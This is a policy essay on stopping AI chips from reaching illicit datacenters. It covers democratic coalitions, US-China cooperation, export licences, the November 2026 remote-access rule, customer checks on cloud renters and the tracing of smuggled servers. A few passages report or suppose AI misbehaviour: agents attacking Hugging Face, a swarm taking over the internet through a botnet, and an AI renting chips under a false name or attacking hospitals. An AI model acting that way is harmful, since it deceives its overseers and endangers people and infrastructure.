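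Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that coalition members could have preferential access to chips, on terms negotiated with them instead of imposed by Washington, and would keep to shared standards on things like datacenter security. Faster approval of joint investments would be another attraction for the companies involved, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a 100 MW American datacenter about $550 million over its life. A member that let chips leak to illicit datacenters could lose these benefits, but the paper has no procedure for withdrawing them, or for closing a site in a country outside the coalition.

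The Trump administration already has a looser scheme called Pax Silica, which aims to secure the AI supply chain with partner countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider it a good first step, but worry that its datacenter plans focus too much on the Gulf.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposes a stricter arrangement in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and work together to deny them to adversaries. Their police and intelligence services would cooperate against misuse, such as terrorists' attempts to make biological weapons with AI. Members would defend one another against hostile AI and share AI's economic benefits, and they would have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit others that met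 its standards, becoming "more and more attractive" to join and less attractive to stay out of. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs.

That last condition means a member's own government would still have to close an illicit site on its territory. The coalition could cut off new chips, repairs and finance far more thoroughly than the United States could alone, because Dutch, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese officials would apply the same rules. But it couldn't stop a host from buying Chinese chips.

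A coalition of democracies is also a poor fit for the ten-hub example. The countries that matter most for smuggling are those where chips change hands, and several of them are not liberal democracies. If the tenth hub is an autocracy, a coalition that admits only democracies will leave the biggest gap open. Amodei would let such countries join later, and the UAE could perhaps meet a test on guarding chips long before it met one on repression. A coalition concerned mainly with diversion would make the first test a condition of membership and deal with repression separately.

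Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Under his proposal, companies could keep training models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

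His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Sam Altman of OpenAI largely agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*.

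The second step could make illicit datacenters more attractive if it came well before the third. A developer who can't train at full speed in California has a new reason to rent computing power somewhere without that limit, and hosts there could charge more for it. The evaluators might notice if a company moved its staff and models abroad, but they would have no access to a new company that had never been part of the system.

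In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) restated the third step as cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. A few weeks later, he said he would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). These positions are compatible if he thinks the condition is very unlikely to be met, but they make the slowdown depend on the Chinese government, which his coalition would shut out of the chip supply.

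### Washington and Beijing together

China had 14% of the world's advanced AI clusters in 2025, according to estimates cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The United States had almost three-quarters, so an agreement between the two would cover close to nine-tenths. Unlike the United States acting alone or with allies, the Chinese government could also stop Chinese chips from reaching a host and pressure countries that ignore Washington.

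The remaining tenth could still supply many illicit sites. If it held 11% of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025, it would have 1.65 million, enough to fill about 80 sites like the example. The two governments would therefore have to press third countries as well as police themselves.

Supporters of cooperation between rivals differ on what the countries should agree to. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes limiting how many gigawatts of new datacenters each country can build, on the theory that even a coarse limit would delay AI that improves itself. Satellites can see gigawatt-scale datacenters, but they would be much less likely to pick out the example site, which uses about 1/38 of a gigawatt. Finer limits would need people on the ground. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who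 work alongside laboratory and datacenter staff, check the hardware by hand and question employees. In an earlier essay, Goldstein and Salib suggested a joint American and Chinese AI laboratory, so that neither country had to fear coming second.

The United States and China don't need to like each other to cooperate. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has Chinese and Western co-authors, looks to past cooperation for ways each country could check the other's safety commitments. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, thinks the two countries could at least give safety work time to catch up. Chinese officials also already do some of the work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that China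 has spent four years building the world's most detailed AI regulations, with compulsory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing innovation.

The terms of a deal with China would be hard to agree on. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China won't sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. That threat would give China a reason to sign, but also a reason to suspect that the real aim is to hold it back. Amodei wants to keep the chip controls whatever happens, which would rule out the most obvious concession the United States could offer. So far the two governments have taken only modest steps, such as agreeing to an incident hotline during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September.

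A deal between the United States and China would leave out everyone else, including the American allies that make chipmaking machines and memory chips. The Dutch government might reasonably ask why it should keep refusing Chinese customers once Washington had made its own deal with Beijing.

The best choice of partner depends on what makes the site illicit. If its only offence is breaking American export law, China has no reason to help and may well be the customer, so a democratic coalition is the natural partner. If the site runs an AI system that attacks banks in both the United States and China, the Chinese government has much the same interest in closing it as the American government. The United States could therefore sensibly work with allies on chips and with China on rogue AI at the same time, as long as it didn't count on China to keep the two issues separate.

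### Objections to chip controls, and the replies

Critics have long argued that chip controls push China to build its own industry. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says the American-Chinese AI race has no winners and many losers, and treats the controls as part of the problem. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House and later joined Anthropic, gave the usual reply in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said China has the talent and the energy, and asked where it would be if it had also had the chips. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies, likewise credits the democracies' lead in computing power partly to export controls.

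Both claims can be true. China was investing heavily in chips from 2014, well before the main controls, but a ban on the best foreign chips gives Chinese chipmakers a captive market, which no subsidy could do. Huawei's output is still under 4% of Nvidia's, so for now the controls have deprived China of far more computing power than they have helped it produce. The later years matter more for illicit datacenters. Once Huawei has chips to spare, a host could fill a site without American parts, and the coalition would lose its best tool. Its present advantage probably won't last, which is a reason to use it now to get an agreement.

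Poorer countries complain instead that controls could shut them out of AI altogether. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governance must also mean access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent and data are scarcest. In 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese UN resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* warns of "digital colonialism", in which a country supplies land and electricity while foreign firms keep the chips and the models.

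Defenders of controls reply that a country can rent computing power without owning any chips, and Amodei's coalition would help to bring AI's benefits to developing countries. But whoever rents out the machines can also switch them off, and the countries complaining know this. Just Security proposes formal pacts that would guarantee access and make a cut-off less likely, modelled on the International Energy Agency, which industrial countries founded after the 1973 oil crisis to share supplies in an emergency. No such pacts exist for AI yet. Offering one would be a fairly easy way for a coalition to show that it intends to share AI's benefits.

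Richer partners worry about being cut off as well. The January 2025 American rule gave only ten of the 27 EU members unrestricted access to chips. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, protested that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". At Davos a year later, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said his country was working with like-minded democracies so that it wouldn't have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (giant cloud companies). France has acted somewhat independently, agreeing in 2025 to host a one-gigawatt datacenter for the UAE. These governments object to Washington alone deciding who gets chips, but they don't oppose guarding them.

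Allies also lose money, some much more than others. China provided over a third of ASML's revenue in 2024, so a stricter Dutch rule costs the Netherlands much more than it costs a country like Britain, which has no comparable company. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China and need American approval to send certain tools there. American firms lose sales too. Applied Materials expected the 2022 controls to reduce its sales by as much as $2.5 billion the following year. Coordination helps by keeping competitors in friendly countries from taking the customers a company gives up. To make up for the remaining losses, Phillips-Robins and colleagues would give allies a bigger share of datacenter investment. That might satisfy a finance ministry but wouldn't do much for ASML, so any coalition that expects the Dutch to keep tightening their rules will probably have to find a more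 direct form of compensation.

The Chinese government objects that safety is a pretext. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and condemns "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China has also used such measures. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which chipmakers need, and has restricted their export.

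People who aren't Chinese may share this suspicion too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say openly that democracies should "collectively dominate the AI value chain". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Slowing every developer tends to preserve their current ranking, and Anthropic is near the top.

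In reply, Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and he did let the evaluators in before anyone required it. His motives matter less than whether the rules apply to the people who write them. An export ban costs the country that imposes it some sales but does not restrict its own datacenters. If coalition members accepted the same inspections and computing limits that they wanted for others, the Chinese objection would be much weaker, and middle powers would find it easier to join.

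The last objection is that excluding countries makes them more likely to host illicit datacenters. In the earlier example, a host that cared only about money had to expect a penalty of about $820 million to be deterred. Suppose that lawful access to AI chips is worth $300 million a year to a country, and a coalition can credibly threaten to cut it off for three years. The country would lose $900 million, which is just enough to deter it. A country that the coalition has already shut out has no access to lose, so the same threat wouldn't deter it, and it has more reason to want the chips. Amodei's reply is that any country that meets the standards can still join. That works only if a likely host could meet the standards and believes that Washington won't change them after the next election.

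## Licensing chip sales and checking who rents computing power

A government that wants to keep AI chips away from an illicit datacenter can require sellers to get an export licence before they ship. This works best while the seller still has the chips. But lawmakers designed export licences for goods, and someone who rents chips over a network receives no goods.

### What a licence application asks

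Suppose the owner of the example site orders its 20,000 H100s as 2,500 servers with eight chips each. The exporter applies for the licence, not the buyer, and the exporter is often a server maker rather than Nvidia. A foreign company that ships controlled American chips between two other countries may also have to apply.

The exporter first checks whether the chip is on the control list. The United States measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS further restricts exports of artificial intelligence and advanced chips to China* (2025), the strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for some chips. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, far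 above both thresholds.

The application gives the number of chips, their price and their intended use. It also names everyone who will handle them, including the buyer, any middlemen, the company that takes delivery and the end user. For the example site, a convincing application would give the building's address, trace the operator's owners up to the ultimate parent company and describe the main customers. If the applicant just wrote "cloud services", and the operator was a three-month-old company with a rented office, officials would have good reason to ask more questions. BIS shares applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which normally have 30 days to give their views.

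If officials approve the sale, they can attach conditions, such as a ban on resale without permission or a duty to report deliveries, and these can also cover remote users. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, officials review license applications for certain chips for China case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* gives Nvidia's H200 as an example of an eligible chip. Applicants must certify that the United States has enough supply, that a third party has tested the chips there, and that safeguards cover who the customers are and who gets remote access.

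Exporters do much of the checking. They must keep records for five years and are liable for what they knew. Under American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't avoid liability by refusing to look. BIS also sends officers to visit buyers, but these visits depend on the host government's cooperation, and in 2024 BIS had only one export control officer for South-East Asia and Australia. Licensing therefore relies largely on promises, with penalties for breaking them.

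### Why a chip licence did not cover remote access

In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that an export happens when a controlled item, or the software or technology behind it, goes abroad. When a customer in Shanghai rents chips in Malaysia, the customer sends in data and gets back results, but the chips stay in Malaysia.

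A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy H100s could still rent thousands of them. Until November 2026, datacenters in South-East Asia could legally supply computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). BIS did warn in May 2025 that an operator might need a licence if it knew that a customer from an arms-embargoed country would use the chips to train AI for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but operators would seldom know this.

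Renting chips is riskier for the customer than owning them, because the operator can monitor how much computing power the customer uses and cut off access. But a customer training a model only needs access until the model is finished. Renting the whole example site for 100 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost $96 million and provide seven times the EU's threshold for training computation. The customer could then download the model's weights and leave.

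### The November 2026 rule

BIS announced a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026. In its press release (2026), BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. The rule uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as a recent executive order requires. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

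The rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the seller knows they will go to a datacenter, "wherever located", that gives significant computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of these places. Officials will review applications case by case.

A datacenter in Norway, with Norwegian owners, can now need a licence for advanced chips because of who its customers are. Sellers already needed a licence to send these chips to China. Some press accounts confused the location of the datacenter with the location of its customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), for example, described new restrictions on datacenters "in countries under U.S. arms embargoes".

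The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are, because BIS thinks these countries have a higher risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. The exemption covers only the country licence, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need permission to serve Chinese companies on a large scale. A table makes these combinations easier to follow.

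| Datacenter | Customers | Does the chip seller need an American licence? |
|---|---|---|
| In China | Any | Yes, under older rules |
| In Norway, owned by a Chinese company | Any | Yes, under a 2023 rule |
| In Norway, Norwegian-owned | Norwegian | No |
| In Norway, Norwegian-owned | Chinese, above the limit | Yes, new |
| In Malaysia, Malaysian-owned | Malaysian | Yes, new |
| In Malaysia, American-owned | Malaysian | No, but the seller must report |
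| In Malaysia, American-owned | Chinese, above the limit | Yes, new |

BIS set the limit for "significant" computing power at a total of 12,000,000 TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. Dividing by the H100's TPP gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Those chips would draw about 1 MW and, at 40% utilisation, take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations. The example site has 26 times as much computing power, so its owner could rent out less than 4% of it to Chinese companies without a licence.

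The limit applies to a single datacenter or to several "linked" ones, which share work over a network as if they were one. If a Chinese developer rented 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected datacenters and linked them itself over the internet, it isn't clear whether the sites would count as linked. There is also some doubt about whether the limit covers all such customers together or each one separately. Morrison Foerster refers to access by "companies", while Wiley refers to "an entity". If the limit covers each customer separately, the example site could serve 26 unrelated Chinese companies and stay within it.

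The rule can also apply to chips that have already reached a datacenter. American export law treats a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item stays where it is. If the example site's owner starts with Norwegian customers and later wants to rent 5,000 of the chips to a Chinese company, the owner needs a licence, despite having had nothing to do with the original export. But since the rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, it doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

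Datacenters that already supplied such customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to withhold later chips than to impose a fine. New chip sales have needed licences since 19 November, though some shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance. The press also got this detail wrong. Garekar reported that the whole rule would start after 90 days, and Johnson reported that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to get licences.

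Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion may also face some legal risk. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule includes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier datacenters that served Chinese companies remotely were legal.

To comply, chip exporters and datacenters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by someone in Macau or an embargoed country. This check is broader than the test for a licence, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Thai company in which a Chinese investor holds 20% might not need a licence, but the datacenter would still have to find out about that stake.

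BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what a shopper or social media user sees next, because it doesn't think they pose the same threat. Garekar gives TikTok's local operations as an example. The exemption could be hard to police, since an operator can switch the same chips from running a recommender to training a language model within a day.

### What the rule adds to earlier ones

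The first American controls on AI chips for China, in October 2022, depended mostly on the chips' destination. The test based on where a company is headquartered dates from November 2023, and BIS confirmed it in May 2026. The new rule extends the controls from companies that own the chips to companies that rent them.

It also formally repeals the Biden administration's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That rule would have given many countries a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework*. A country could have doubled its quota by giving assurances to the American government. The repeal also removes a licensing category for AI model weights.

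In January 2025 BIS told chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled datacenter chip unless they could show otherwise. BIS's *Implementation of additional due diligence measures for advanced computing integrated circuits* (2025) gave them several ways to do so. A less noticed part of the new rule removes some of these options for designers from certain countries, which should make it harder for a front company to order AI chips from a factory while pretending they are for something else.

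The Commerce Department can add countries to the list of five, so if smugglers move to a new country, it can require licences there too. This partly addresses the problem of the tenth hub. The department also intends to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and has warned that it might restrict imports from them or downgrade their status under export rules.

### Permits and licences in other countries

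Malaysia's 2025 permit requirement doesn't cover American AI chips that stay in a Malaysian datacenter and serve a foreign customer. When Washington's new rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told datacenter operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government planned to notify 117 approved projects once it had official word of the requirements. The government also asked Washington to explain how the rule applied to datacenter services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The minister's advice to comply is helpful, but it doesn't create an offence under Malaysian law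 that the country's officers could investigate.

Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but it acts against companies that use Singapore to get around them or that break its own laws. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that it can also help American officials carry out checks. In June 2025 BIS officers inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based datacenter company, after Singapore's police and customs had begun investigating possible false declarations. Most of the chips that Singapore's companies buy never go there. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1% of the chips were for use in the country. Singapore's customs officers can't inspect a server that goes straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, so company records in Singapore may be more useful than inspections at its port.

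In the EU, national authorities issue export licences under a common regulation and a shared list. Most listed goods can move freely between member states, so a chip can go from Ireland to Poland without a licence. The EU has no general test based on where a buyer's parent company is based, and its rules deal mainly with goods, software and technology, not rented computing time. A German cloud company could therefore break the American rule without breaking European export law.

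Japan and South Korea matter more for the equipment and memory needed to make the chips. Japan's 2023 rules require licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment. South Korea also licenses exports of strategic goods, but the tightest restriction on its memory makers comes from the United States, which in December 2024 used the foreign direct product rule to cover sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Taiwan, which assembles many of the world's AI servers, added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply them.

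The Gulf states mostly rely on terms agreed with Washington. Sellers have needed a licence to send advanced chips there since 2023. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they meet security and reporting requirements. These conditions give the United States more detailed control than a general rule would, as long as both companies want more chips.

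These systems also measure chips differently. The EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan base their lists largely on the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose main entry for computers measures 64-bit arithmetic. Scientists need that precision for simulations, but AI developers mostly don't. A server with eight H100s can do about 270 trillion 64-bit operations a second. The Wassenaar formula multiplies this by 0.9, giving a score of about 245, well above the limit of 70. Nvidia's newer B300 has much less 64-bit capability, so a server with eight of them scores only about 9 and the main entry would not cover it, even though it is far better for AI. Another entry on the list might still cover it.

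The duties also differ. Imagine that a Singaporean company with no Chinese owners builds the example site in Malaysia, fills it with servers from Taiwan and rents half of it to a Chinese AI developer. Under American law, the seller needs a licence both for the country and for the customer. Malaysia would require a permit only if the chips left the country. Singapore would have a case if, for instance, the company had lied to Singapore's customs service. Taiwan would mainly check whether a restricted buyer was involved. All four governments say they oppose diversion, but the rental itself clearly breaks only American law.

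### How a cloud company would check its customers

Banks already have to identify their customers and report suspicious ones. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar know-your-customer scheme for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. Governments would set a threshold of computing power high enough to exempt ordinary customers and adjust it as AI developed. Cloud companies would keep records and report high-risk customers.

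The American government tried to introduce something like this in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who were training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department did not finish the rule before the Biden administration left office, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting. The November 2026 rule brings back some of the checking by making it a condition of keeping one's chips.

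At the example site, checks could begin when a customer opens an account. A customer who wants one server for a week might give a name, a means of payment and the country of its headquarters. A customer who wants hundreds of chips should have to provide company records, the names of the people in charge and a plausible reason for needing them.

A threshold based on each customer's use would not be enough on its own. If the American limit covers all restricted customers together, 95 Chinese companies that each rented one eight-chip server would reach it. The operator therefore needs to know at least where its small customers are based. It also has to find out who its resellers' customers are, since a local company that rents 2,000 chips might be renting them out to someone else.

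Ownership is harder to check than identity. Suppose a customer is a start-up in Singapore. A fund in the Cayman Islands owns 60% of it, and a company in Shenzhen put up 70% of the fund's money. The Shenzhen company's indirect share is then:

0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, or 42%

The 2024 proposal used 25% as one test of who really owned a customer. This stake is well above that threshold, but it wouldn't count under a test based on majority ownership. If the Shenzhen company also chooses the fund's managers, it controls the start-up whatever the percentage is. The operator would need the fund's own documents to find out who chooses the managers, and a Cayman fund may be reluctant to provide them.

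Once a customer is using the chips, the operator can watch for changes in use without reading the customer's data. A customer that said it ran a shopping website but keeps 3,000 chips busy day and night for two months is probably training an AI model. The operator can ask for an explanation and tell the authorities if the answer is poor. The 2024 proposal would have given the operator 15 days to report a relevant training run.

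Suspending an account is much easier than getting chips back from a smuggler, because the operator can do it in minutes. But the operator needs to be fairly sure before it acts, and it should keep the logs and a copy of the customer's files for investigators. Suppose 20 of an operator's 5,000 customers are fronts, and its checks catch 80% of the fronts and wrongly flag 2% of the honest customers. The checks would flag 16 fronts and about 100 honest customers, so suspending every flagged account would hurt about six honest customers for each front. A human review and a quick appeal would be worth the delay in most cases, but perhaps not if a customer's AI were attacking a hospital.

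The scheme has to work across companies as well as borders. A front company that fails one cloud provider's checks can try another, or split its order among ten. Providers could share the names of customers they have turned away, as banks sometimes do, or report large customers to a government office that compares the lists.

None of these measures helps much if the datacenter's operator is complicit, because an operator serving illicit customers would keep convincing records of fictitious ones. Know-your-customer checks are most useful when an honest operator is dealing with a customer who hides their identity, including an AI system that rents chips under a false name.

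The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, takes a more direct approach. It would let BIS control remote access itself, without having to find an export or transfer of the chips, which could close the apparent gap for datacenters inside the United States. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and by March Latham & Watkins was advising companies about it in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

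### The cost in privacy and trade

Customers have legitimate reasons not to tell a cloud company everything. A drug company may not want rivals to learn that it has suddenly rented 1,000 chips, and a human rights group may fear that its name will reach a hostile government. A database of customers' passports and ownership records would also attract hackers. Cloud companies can reduce these risks by keeping only the information they need and deleting it after a fixed period.

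Checking what customers do with the chips is more intrusive than checking who they are. Because recommender systems are exempt, an operator may have to find out what a Chinese customer is running to know whether it needs a licence. Nervous operators might refuse anyone with a Chinese connection, including small companies that the rule was not meant to affect. Banks have similarly turned away charities and money-transfer firms in risky countries, since losing a small customer costs them less than a fine.

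Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of datacenter investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that datacenters and cloud computing brought in 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026 alone, but some projects depend on demand from Chinese AI companies. Lenders were worried even before the rule came out. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that bankers said on 13 November that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian datacenters had stopped. A smuggling investigation was also under way, so the later rule can't be the only reason for the trouble with financing.

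The exemption for American companies makes the burden more uneven. Garekar expects a two-tier market in Singapore, in which local and other foreign operators need licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't need the country licence. One reasonable argument for the exemption is that American officials can punish an American company much more easily than a Malaysian one. But it also gives American companies an advantage over local competitors, and governments that already suspect Washington of using security to help its own industry will notice this. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the rule for American firms on 1 December but rejected limits on investors from other countries. Those investors need the new country licence.

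## Following chips after they are sold

An export licence records where a buyer has promised to keep its chips. Officials can later check that promise by comparing countries' trade statistics, following the paperwork on particular machines, or having the chips report roughly where they are. All these methods miss some diversion and can make honest trade look suspicious.

### Comparing two countries' trade records

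What one country exports to another should roughly match what the second country records as imports from the first. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, made this comparison for Epoch AI. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports:

$3.8 billion − $0.6 billion = $3.2 billion

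In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers valued some AI servers they had seized at about $407,000 each. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy about 7,900 servers. With eight chips in each, those servers would fill three sites like the example.

According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal within China, so a Chinese importer has little reason to lie to Chinese customs. The exporter in Malaysia has good reason to lie, because an honest declaration could reveal a breach of American law and, since July 2025, of Malaysia's own permit rule. Smuggling would therefore make China's recorded imports from Malaysia larger than Malaysia's recorded exports to China.

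Some ordinary trade would also make the two countries' records disagree. Customs services usually record imports by the country where the goods were made, and exports by the last destination known when the goods leave. If a factory in Malaysia sells servers to a distributor in Singapore, which later resells them to a buyer in Shanghai, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China may record an import from Malaysia. Malaysia makes a lot of servers. TrendForce (2025) relayed a report that Super Micro's new capacity in the state of Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, though these racks need not contain restricted chips.

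The two customs services may also file the same machine under different product codes, and Tom's Hardware points out that the codes alone can't separate AI servers from cheap laptops. Some of the AI servers were legal, since Nvidia could sell its H20 chip to China for part of the period. Freight and insurance raise the recorded value of imports, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January, but these effects are far too small to explain the gap between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion.

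Analysts can test some of these explanations by dividing the value of a month's imports by the number of machines. An average of $8,000 probably means ordinary servers, while $400,000 probably means AI hardware. Analysts can also check whether Malaysia recorded unusually large exports to Singapore or Hong Kong in the same months, which would suggest that the missing $3.2 billion went there first. That would explain the gap in the statistics, though the distributor in Singapore might still have been breaking the law.

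The method also misses chips that smugglers misdescribe at both export and import, or send by another route, so $3.2 billion is neither a minimum nor a maximum. Since trade statistics don't name companies, no prosecutor could build a case on them. They are most useful for deciding which routes customs officers should watch.

### Purchases, owners and serial numbers

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit networks through public records, looked for individual transactions instead. It found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were a small part of larger contracts. It also found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips in trade data, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong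 and China between 2023 and 2025.

These records list buyers, products and dates. But a contract proves only that a university agreed to buy a chip. The supplier may not have delivered it, or may have had it in China since before the controls. The shipping records can miss smuggled chips, because they depend on somebody having described the goods fairly honestly, and the most careful smugglers are the most likely to be missing. C4ADS considers its totals almost certainly too low, which seems right. The 50 shipments are good evidence that the routes exist, but they don't reliably measure how much travels along them. Together they come to less than half a percent of the gap that Juniewicz found.

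A much larger suspicion concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore datacenter company that American officers visited in June 2025. C4ADS cites press reports that it was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025, and says that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Bloomberg reported, in a passage that Epoch AI quotes, that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, and that Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of some 86,000 at its sites:

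136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

Most of the missing chips seem to be Nvidia's newer Blackwell models. Epoch AI estimates them at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough for five and a half example sites. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia's staff didn't count, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) set out the history of the case in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. After the visit, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation, which is still open.

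A week after the statement, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods. BIS will refuse licences for these seven by default. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, and notes that BIS did not say in the rule that any diversion took place. It found no report of criminal charges. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. One of the other six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which says that Apex never diverted restricted chips.

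Serial numbers have since provided more precise evidence about the Shanghai datacenter described earlier. Bloomberg found those of a system with 72 Blackwell chips in Chinese documents. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the system, matched them to one it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Gigabyte has not named the customer and says it doesn't know how the system got to China. It requires customers to promise in writing that they won't divert servers, but that evidently didn't prevent this one from reaching Shanghai.

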